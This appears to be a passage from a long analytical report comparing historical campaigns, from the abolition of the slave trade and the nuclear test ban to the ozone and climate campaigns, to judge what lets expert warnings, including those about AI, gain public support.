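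In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel says he thinks ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances strong enough to defeat opponents. He rejects the common belief that the best new ideas drive science forward. He admits that the evidence is thin, because it comes from case studies chosen one at a time, which show little about the wider conditions in which such movements arise. The theory also covers only support within a profession, and a group could win over every department in its field while the public remained unaware of it.

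### What dissident elites bring and what they lack

A dissident elite is a minority that has high standing in an institution or profession and publicly opposes its course. Researchers who leave a frontier AI company and warn against its plans are an example.

Dissidents' main asset is credibility, because people tend to believe someone who speaks against their own employer or financial interest. Benford and Snow describe how peace groups invited a retired admiral and other former members of the defence establishment to their rallies for this reason. Dissidents also know things that outsiders don't, such as which safety tests a company skipped, and they can often get a meeting with a legislator or a journalist.

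A hundred eminent signatories are enough for a newspaper story but too few to decide an election. Many people also distrust these critics for having helped build the technology they now oppose, and nearly half of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. The critics don't share most of the public's everyday worries either. An AI catastrophe would kill both a well-paid engineer and a truck driver, but only the truck driver is likely to worry about paying the electricity bill.

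Dissidents who resign lose access, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Those who stay avoid this but have to be careful about what they say. Their warnings are also elite cues, which lose much of their effect when equally eminent colleagues contradict them. To win mass support, they need to work with organizations that have members.

### Turchin's surplus of elites

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues in *End Times* (2023) that political upheaval becomes likely when many more people want elite positions than can have them. If 1,100 people compete for 1,000 positions, 100 are disappointed. Increasing the number of competitors by about a third, to 1,500, increases the number disappointed fivefold, to 500. In his account, some of the losers turn against the system and recruit ordinary people whose living standards have stagnated.

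Turchin sums this up in an index of political stress:

stress = popular discontent × elite frustration × weakness of state finances

Because he multiplies the three factors, doubling the number of frustrated elites has little effect if everyone else is content. In 2010 he forecast in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would become more unstable over the following decade. Supporters cite the American riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 as evidence for the forecast.

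One successful forecast is weak evidence for the theory, since a pandemic and a police killing also contributed to the unrest of 2020. Many historians doubt the whole approach. One of them, Robert Darnton, wrote in 1999 that most of his profession had stopped believing in general laws. An elite surplus is also hard to measure because the theory doesn't define who belongs to the elite. Counting millionaires may show a surplus in a different decade than counting law graduates.

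The theory also fits AI safety specialists badly. Companies compete to hire them, and some have given up well-paid jobs to speak out. Even if Turchin is right about upheaval in general, a surplus of elites could supply leaders to any cause, so his index can't predict which cause will win public support.

### The campaign against the slave trade, 1787 to 1807

On 22 May 1787, twelve men met at a London printing shop and formed a committee to end Britain's slave trade. Nine were Quakers, members of a small religious group that had already turned against slaveholding. Quakers couldn't sit in Parliament, so the committee relied on William Wilberforce, a member of Parliament and a friend of the prime minister.

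Some of the best witnesses against the slave trade had worked in it. John Newton had commanded slave ships, and Alexander Falconbridge had been a surgeon on them. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and campaigned with other Africans in London.

The committee asked Parliament to ban only the slave trade, although one founder, Granville Sharp, wanted to attack slavery as well. Members thought Parliament would be more willing to regulate shipping than to take away planters' property. They also hoped planters would treat the people they already held less brutally if they couldn't buy more.

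Few Britons had seen a slave ship, so campaigners printed a plan of one, the *Brookes*, showing more than 400 people lying side by side. Quaker contacts, churches and local committees distributed the material and collected signatures. About 100 petitions reached Parliament in 1788, including one from Manchester with more than 10,000 names.

In 1791 the House of Commons rejected Wilberforce's bill by 163 votes to 88, and many supporters stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved people. William Fox calculated in a pamphlet that if a family using five pounds of sugar a week gave it up for 21 months, it would prevent the enslavement or murder of one person. The arithmetic was doubtful, but it gave each household a reason to think its own effort would achieve something, which Olson's campaigner can't believe. Women, who had no vote and rarely signed petitions, could take part too. Thomas Clarkson,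 the committee's travelling investigator, estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar.

The next year, Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, from a population of roughly ten million. The Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, by 1796, but the House of Lords put off a decision to hear witnesses. West Indian planters and merchants each had far more to lose than any petitioner had to gain, and they had between 20 and 60 allies in the Commons.

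The abolitionists then lost their opportunity. Enslaved people had risen in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, so opponents could call abolition a revolutionary idea. The committee stopped meeting in 1797 and revived only in 1804. In 1806 its allies got Parliament to ban British traders from supplying foreign colonies, presenting the ban as a way to weaken wartime enemies. The law ended more than half of the slave trade. A new prime minister, Lord Grenville, favoured abolishing the rest, and the Commons agreed in February 1807 by 283 votes to 16. Slavery itself remained legal in the colonies until the 1830s.

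The final vote came fifteen years after the largest wave of petitions, so mass support was not enough to change the law. Historians disagree about how much it contributed. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition cost little because the West Indian economy was in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament ended it. If he is right, public pressure probably mattered more.

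### Technocracy, 1932 and 1933

The Technocrats got more publicity in six months than the abolitionists got in their first year, but achieved much less. Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer, formed the Committee on Technocracy in 1932 with Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University. The committee studied how much energy and labour American industry used, and concluded that machines had made production so efficient that wages and prices could no longer distribute what factories produced. Scott wanted engineers to run the economy and to replace money with certificates based on energy.

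About a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and newspapers and magazines gave the idea enormous coverage. Reporters soon discovered that Scott had exaggerated his qualifications, while economists and other engineers attacked his figures. On 13 January 1933 he gave a rambling speech on national radio that left listeners unsure what he wanted done. Ten days later Rautenstrauch and several colleagues broke with him, and the committee fell apart.

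Scott gave people who fully accepted his diagnosis almost nothing to do about it. He proposed no bill to Congress, ran no candidates, and thought elections were useless. Franklin Roosevelt took office that March with programmes of relief and public works, and many historians think these took away Scott's audience. William Akin, who wrote a history of the movement, thought the Technocrats' failure to work out how they would gain power mattered more.

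The Utopian Society of America, an offshoot of Technocracy founded in Los Angeles in September 1933, is some evidence for Akin's view. It borrowed ideas from Technocracy but recruited through meetings in people's homes, and it expected each new member to bring in others. By its own count, it had more than 500,000 members in 1934. Most of them left the following year in disputes over money and undemocratic leadership, but the ideas evidently attracted people once there were meetings to attend.

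### Six conditions for judging later campaigns

The theories suggest six conditions to look for in other campaigns. They are a checklist, and nobody has tested them as a law.

| Condition | What to ask | Slave trade | Technocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Can people see the damage, or a convincing picture of it? | Yes, after campaigners publicised it | Yes, mass unemployment |
| Personal stake | Do supporters expect to gain or lose something themselves? | Few did | Yes |
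| Simple demand | Can a supporter put it in one sentence, and can an official grant it? | Yes | No |
| Existing organizations | Can the campaign recruit through churches, unions or clubs? | Yes | Hardly any |
| Unity among the experts | Do people with inside knowledge agree in public? | Partly, since some admirals defended the trade | No |
| Political opening | Can those in power act, and might they want to? | In 1792, and again from 1806 | Yes, but Roosevelt used it |

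McAdam's view that divisions in the elite help a movement refers to the people who hold power, so it is consistent with the need for unity among experts. Campaigners can find allies in office when a government is split over AI, but disagreement among the scientists warning about AI gives the government a reason to wait.

The Technocrats had visible harm and a personal stake, the two conditions closest to plain grievance, and still failed. The abolitionists succeeded although few of their supporters had anything to gain. This fits McCarthy and Zald's view that discontent is the easy part of building a movement. Two cases can't prove it, though, because six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and these campaigns cover only two of them.

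Anyone who already knows how a campaign ended will also be tempted to find conditions that fit, a mistake Benford admitted to. It is fairer to judge each condition by what people could have known before the outcome. Campaigners can create some of the conditions themselves, as the abolitionists did when they printed the plan of the *Brookes*.

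## Scientists against nuclear weapons, 1945 to the 1980s

American scientists and their allies tried four times between 1945 and the 1980s to limit nuclear weapons or change who controlled them. One attempt ended in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and another in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The largest campaign, for a freeze on nuclear weapons, had the support of about seven in ten Americans but never got the agreement it sought.

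### Private appeals in the summer of 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, wrote to the government about how to use it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep the weapon to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

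The Franck Report warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make other countries distrust any American plan to control the bomb. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It also made the less idealistic argument that, if international control was hopeless, the United States should put off even a demonstration so that its rivals would start the race later.

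Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the government the opposite advice. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. They also said they had no special competence in politics. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite scientists at least as eminent as the critics.

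Leo Szilard, one of the seven, tried again a month later with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, the laboratory he directed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August and then had it filed away. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, Truman never saw it.

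Groves also had the results of a secret ballot of 150 Chicago scientists, which Daniels set out in a memo, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese observers, then offer another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
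| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it | 3 | 2% |

An official could say that 87% of the scientists accepted military use, because the first three options all eventually allowed full use of the bomb. Szilard could have said that 83% wanted a demonstration first, because the middle three options all began with one. "Military demonstration in Japan" could also mean anything from an explosion over an empty bay to an attack on a naval base.

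Secrecy laws kept the scientists from appealing to the public, so they had to guess what it would think. Americans had told pollsters that they opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, and Franck's committee hoped they would feel the same about atomic weapons. But in August 1945, 85% told Gallup that they approved of the bombings, and 69% said that the development of the bomb was a good thing. Respondents knew that the war was ending and knew little about radiation, so the polls aren't quite a fair test of the committee's guess. Still, a public appeal that summer would probably have failed.

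### Civilian control and the failure of international control

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak openly, and they soon had a bill in Congress to oppose. In October 1945, Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run the country's atomic energy commission and would have sent researchers to prison for sharing information. Its House sponsor allowed one day of hearings.

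*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how scientists at the project's main sites debated the bill by telegram and telephone, then sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists were not unanimous, as Oppenheimer supported the bill and many at Los Alamos were loyal to him. But the House committee received many protests, and TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that committee members had begun to rewrite the bill.

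The scientists' new federation had a small office and one secretary. It made up for this with allies that had members across the country, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill in December. The Senate added a committee to represent the armed forces, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, putting five civilians in charge of atomic energy.

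This victory is consistent with Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones, since the scientists were few and were defending their own working lives. The senators also needed their knowledge, and a special Senate committee spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists. The scientists were contesting only who should run the American programme, and the civilian commission went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

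The scientists' larger aim was international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and keep its veto. At the end of December, ten countries voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. The Department of Energy's history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

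The American public wouldn't have pushed for the plan either. Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews about the bomb with a national sample in the summer of 1946. Although 98% had heard of the bomb, a third couldn't say even in general terms what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, which most took to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Many of them had just said that other countries would soon be able to make the bomb anyway.

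Only a quarter admitted they were worried, and half said they weren't worried at all. One man, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, asked, "So why should I worry about the bomb?"

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and made all 23 crew members ill. One of them died that September.

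Fallout also travelled much further. One of its components, strontium-90, settles on grass that cows eat and passes into their milk. Because strontium behaves like calcium in the body, children who drink the milk store the strontium in their bones and teeth, where half of it is still radioactive almost 30 years later. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium levels had risen as testing increased.

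The chemist Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in 1954, wrote a petition calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries had signed it by the time he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. The physicist Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, replied that fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight.

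The two men could both have been right about the size of the risk. If fallout gave each person one chance in 100,000 of a fatal cancer, hardly anyone would have reason to change their habits. But among the three billion people then alive, it would kill 30,000:

3,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 30,000

Opponents of nuclear testing soon had organisations to join. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement and had about 25,000 members a year later. In 1961 thousands of mothers left their homes and jobs for a day to protest, and founded Women Strike for Peace. In 1962 SANE published an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, America's best-known adviser on raising children, said he was worried about the tests.

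Public support for a test ban depended on what the Soviet Union did. In spring 1957, 63% of Americans told Gallup that the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war in October 1962. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. About 80% of Americans supported it by September, when the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

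### Why fallout moved people when annihilation had not

Fallout was a much smaller danger than nuclear war, but it brought more people out to protest. Eberhart's interviews suggest an explanation. Most of the people who weren't worried in 1946 accepted that the bomb was dangerous, and only about one in seven argued that it posed no threat. The others said that worrying wouldn't help, that they were too busy, or that it was the government's job.

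These answers made less sense once fallout from nuclear tests had contaminated milk. A nuclear war might never happen, but the tests had already put strontium in children's teeth. A mother could hardly leave the problem to the government that was carrying out the tests, and she could do something herself, even if it was only mailing a tooth to St. Louis. Some of Eberhart's respondents had been reassured by the idea that nobody would dare to use so terrible a weapon, but governments were now testing it several times a month.

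Eberhart had predicted that repeating the facts would not make people much more concerned, but that a threatening incident would. The *Lucky Dragon* was such an incident. Americans also had more reason to fear a war by the late 1950s, because the Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946, now had hydrogen bombs. Some of the people who marched against fallout may have been protesting the threat of war too.

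*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, found that Americans' views on arms control changed in response to events in the news. It found no evidence that opinions spread down from a well-informed elite, as John Zaller's theory of elite cues would suggest. It also found that people knew about twice as much about nuclear weapons as about agreements to limit them. This gap mattered less for fallout, because anyone who understood the problem could see the remedy.

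Moving the tests underground removed their most visible harm. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* reports that many activists, like the general public, believed the nuclear crisis was over. Some went back to private life, and others turned their attention to the Vietnam War. *Nuclear Protest Movements* attributes the campaign's decline largely to its success.

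### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would agree with them if they changed one word and called for a *bilateral* halt, in which the Soviet Union would stop too. Her proposal, published in 1980, called on both countries to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

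*The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner's history of the freeze campaign, describes how carefully its organisers sought mainstream support. They put their headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast, and brought freeze resolutions to churches, unions and town meetings. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze supported it. The Catholic Church, the main Protestant denominations, 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO eventually supported it too.

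On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% favoured the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

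President Reagan, who wanted to build more nuclear weapons, sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze and claimed that foreign agents had helped start it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement. In March 1983, Reagan offered the public an alternative to the freeze, a space-based defence that would shoot down Soviet missiles.

The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding, and later that month the House voted money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated its own version. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states. News coverage of the freeze had already fallen, and the freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

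Graham studied four earlier arms control negotiations and concluded that the political system does what the public wants when 70% to 79% of people agree. The freeze was a new test of this rule, and its outcome contradicted it.

One reason may be that the 72% support was weaker than it looked. In a *New York Times*/CBS poll from May 1982, most respondents turned against a freeze if it would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, or if either side could cheat without being caught. Opponents of the freeze said both would happen.

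Low salience is another reason. Reagan won about 59% of the vote in 1984. If support for a freeze among voters was still 72%, at least 31% of them wanted a freeze and voted for the man who had blocked it:

72 + 59 − 100 = 31

### The six conditions

The six conditions from the previous section help to compare the four attempts. The second column covers only civilian control.

| Condition | Appeals of 1945 | Civilian control | Test ban | Freeze |
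|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | No, the bomb was secret | Partly, in pictures of Hiroshima | Yes, in milk and teeth | No, only a possible war |
| Personal stake | Little | High for scientists | Yes, for parents | Yes, but remote |
| Simple demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing organisations | None | Yes | Some | Very many |
| Unity among the experts | No | Partly | No | No |
| Political opening | No | Yes, Congress was undecided | Yes, by 1963 | In the House, but not with Reagan |

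Scientists never agreed on the test ban. Edward Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate, and it was ratified anyway, so unity among experts can't be essential to a campaign's success. Unity may matter less when parents can read measurements of strontium-90 in their own children's teeth than when they have to rely on an expert's forecast.

The freeze campaign had far more organisations behind it than the opponents of testing did, but it lacked a visible harm to point to and a president willing to act. A House vote could not make up for the president's unwillingness, because only the president can negotiate a treaty.

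### Who deserves the credit

Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of these movements and a peace activist, thinks they changed policy a great deal. According to a Wilson Center summary of his work, he credits public pressure with the testing halt of 1958 and with Kennedy's signing of the 1963 treaty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that came out of the scientists' movement, also published an account that attributed the treaty "in large part" to the protests.

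Other explanations of the treaty put less weight on public pressure. Protesters had demanded a test ban for more than five years without getting one, and the governments signed ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The treaty also suited the two powers because they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, while countries such as China would find it harder to catch up.

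The missile crisis can't explain the 1958 testing halt, which came four years earlier. Nor does a crisis over missiles in Cuba explain why the treaty banned the tests that caused fallout. Public pressure would explain that, but so would the difficulty of checking for underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but checking for underground tests seemed to require foreign inspectors, and the two governments couldn't agree on how many to allow. Protest probably put a test ban on the agenda and kept it there, while the governments' own interests decided how far the ban would go.

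The freeze is harder to judge because Wittner credits it with events that came after it had faded. His best evidence is from the years when it was strong. In April 1982, a month after senators had announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a possible threat in the 1984 election. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, dates the first effects to early 1981, when Western European leaders pressed the administration to resume talks on missiles in Europe. Most Americans had not yet heard of the freeze, so the credit for those first effects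 belongs to protest in Europe.

Reagan signed no major arms agreement until 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than two years, and had his own reasons to cut military spending. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. His admirers say his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the peace movement's ideas, and quotes him saying so in 1988. But Gorbachev was then trying to win over the Western public, so his praise for its peace movements is weak evidence that they had influenced him.

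Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* offers better evidence for part of Wittner's claim by looking inside the Soviet government. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences, and Soviet participants took ideas about arms control home to their leaders. According to a review in Physics Today, Evangelista traces this influence through Nikita Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban. Soviet and American officials tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

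Scientists who persuade leaders directly do not need mass support, but their influence depends heavily on who is in power. According to Evangelista, the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but a leader they persuaded could act without winning over a legislature. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the next year he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that foreigners could verify a test ban. The Reagan administration declined to join the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

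## Expert warnings on pesticides, ozone, climate and genetic engineering

Climate scientists agree more than the experts in almost any other public controversy, yet their warnings have led to less action than they called for. Most experts disagreed with European campaigners against genetically modified crops, but the campaigners still kept the crops out of most fields. In five cases since 1962, campaigners did best where people could easily replace what they had to give up.

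The nuclear campaigners had faced governments. In most of these cases the opponent was an industry with a product to defend.

### Pesticides, 1962 to 1972

American farmers began using the insecticide DDT widely after 1945. Some scientists were already warning about it, but according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), widespread public concern began with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962. Carson, a former government biologist, described birds dying after spraying, and her title referred to a spring without birdsong. The book was a best-seller for 31 months, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *A Noisy Half Century*.

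The chemical industry attacked *Silent Spring* before it was published. One manufacturer threatened to sue the publisher, and a trade association spent $25,000 on publicity (other accounts say $250,000), according to Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*. In April 1963 CBS broadcast an hour-long programme about the dispute. Carson, who was dying of cancer, came across as calm, while an industry spokesman in a white lab coat said following her teachings would return people to the Dark Ages. Six weeks later President Kennedy's science advisers supported her main claims, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Silent Spring on Television*.

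The ban on DDT took another nine years. Four government reports between 1963 and 1969 recommended phasing it out, and environmental groups began going to court in 1967. In January 1971 a court order forced the new EPA to start cancelling the remaining permits. DDT companies demanded a hearing, at which 125 expert witnesses testified and the transcript ran to 9,312 pages. The hearing examiner sided with the companies, but the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him and banned nearly all remaining uses from the end of 1972.

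Carson deserves only part of the credit for the decline in American use of DDT. Use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before her book came out, and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971, the year before the ban. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) attributes the decline to resistant insects and better alternatives as well as to public concern and regulation. Some of the alternatives were more poisonous than DDT to the people spraying them, so the government had to train farmers to handle them.

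### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, a gas that protects people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed ozone being destroyed in this way.

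Americans responded quickly to warnings about ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) shows a smaller fall of 41% in the CFCs released by sprays, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Some of that drop came from companies switching to other propellants. Sunstein thinks people acted because skin cancer was easy to picture and spray cans were easy to give up.

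DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told the Senate that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative" and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. Federal agencies still banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978.

Then progress stopped for several years. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams soon used more CFCs than the spray-can ban had saved. Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* that it had taken 14 years for him to get many speaking invitations again.

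In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. The following year DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that it did so partly for profit. CFCs had become a low-margin product. DuPont had an advantage in developing substitutes and expected to sell them for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

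Most customers could afford the switch to substitutes because CFCs were a small part of the cost of what they bought. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that cost ten times as much would add $18 to the price, or less than 4%.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then cut consumption by about half by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Governments later strengthened it into a full phase-out. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's estimate that countries have eliminated 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Unusual winds made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but scientists still expect it to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

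In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Roger Pielke doubts that public opinion drove the ozone treaty. In a poll taken a few months after governments adopted it, Americans ranked ozone 14th among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. This is good evidence that the treaty didn't depend on strong public concern at the time. But the public had already helped a lot in the 1970s by buying fewer spray cans, which made CFCs less profitable and left DuPont with a smaller business to defend.

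### Climate since 1988

On 23 June 1988, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Expert agreement grew over the next two decades. In 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of climate research papers and found none that rejected the view that people were warming the planet.

Many Americans got a different impression. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway trace a method that tobacco companies developed in the 1950s. A company that can't refute a scientific finding can keep the question looking open by paying for research into other possible causes, recruiting credentialed sceptics and asking journalists to give both sides equal room. It then tells legislators to wait for certainty. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and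 Conway found that the same few physicists disputed the harm from smoking, acid rain, CFCs and greenhouse gases. Some had worked on Cold War weapons and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, so money wasn't their only motive.

The method influenced newspaper coverage. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American papers gave roughly equal attention to the human and natural explanations of warming. The experiments on consensus messages suggest that visible dissent can weaken support for action.

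But sowing doubt can't alone explain why climate policy stalled, because DuPont had tried much the same thing and lost. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and The New York Times* (2019) points to the difference between the products. CFCs had a few modest uses, and their makers also sold other chemicals. Fossil fuels power transport, heating, farming and industry, and many companies sell almost nothing else. Households would also notice a doubling of their fuel bills far more than an extra $18 on a refrigerator.

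Sunstein makes a similar argument about governments. American officials estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165, so limiting CFCs was worth the cost even if other countries did nothing. Influential estimates suggested that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States more than the country would gain. In a 2008 reply, Daniel Magraw objected that this comparison understated the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis was an unreliable guide.

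Partisan division doesn't explain the first defeats either. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Gallup found at the time that roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats said global warming had already begun. Party leaders later took opposing sides, and by 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats but about four in ten Republicans said it had begun, as Zaller's theory would predict.

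About two-thirds of Americans now say they are at least somewhat worried about global warming, but few base their vote on it. In the 2026 Gallup poll that ranked AI tenth of 11 issues, climate change came last. Campaigners have still had major successes, including the Paris Agreement of 2015 and large American subsidies for clean energy in 2022, though Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. Even so, the world now emits well over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did when Hansen testified.

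### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to ones in the human gut. Colleagues feared what might happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

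The following February about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for experiments with a higher estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

This was the fastest of the five responses, and it needed no public campaign. The scientists who proposed the pause had to stop their own work, knew most of the others in the field, and expected the pause to be short. Few companies had money at stake yet. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

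The public got involved when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier genetic engineering experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in the summer of 1976, where eminent scientists testified on both sides. The city council asked for a halt to the work and appointed a panel of residents, including nurses and an engineer but no molecular biologists. In January 1977 the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than the federal ones, and the council passed a law along those lines the next month.

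The federal government relaxed its rules over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. No known outbreak has come from the research. Some of the letter's signatories, notably James Watson, later regretted signing it.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe since 1996

Europeans did not reject genetically modified (GM) food from the start. In 1996 two British supermarket chains introduced a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. But in March of that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn American soybeans arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained GM soy.

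Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged the work flawed, but by the end of 1999 the main British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban GM cultivation, which more than half did. European farmers have since grown only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

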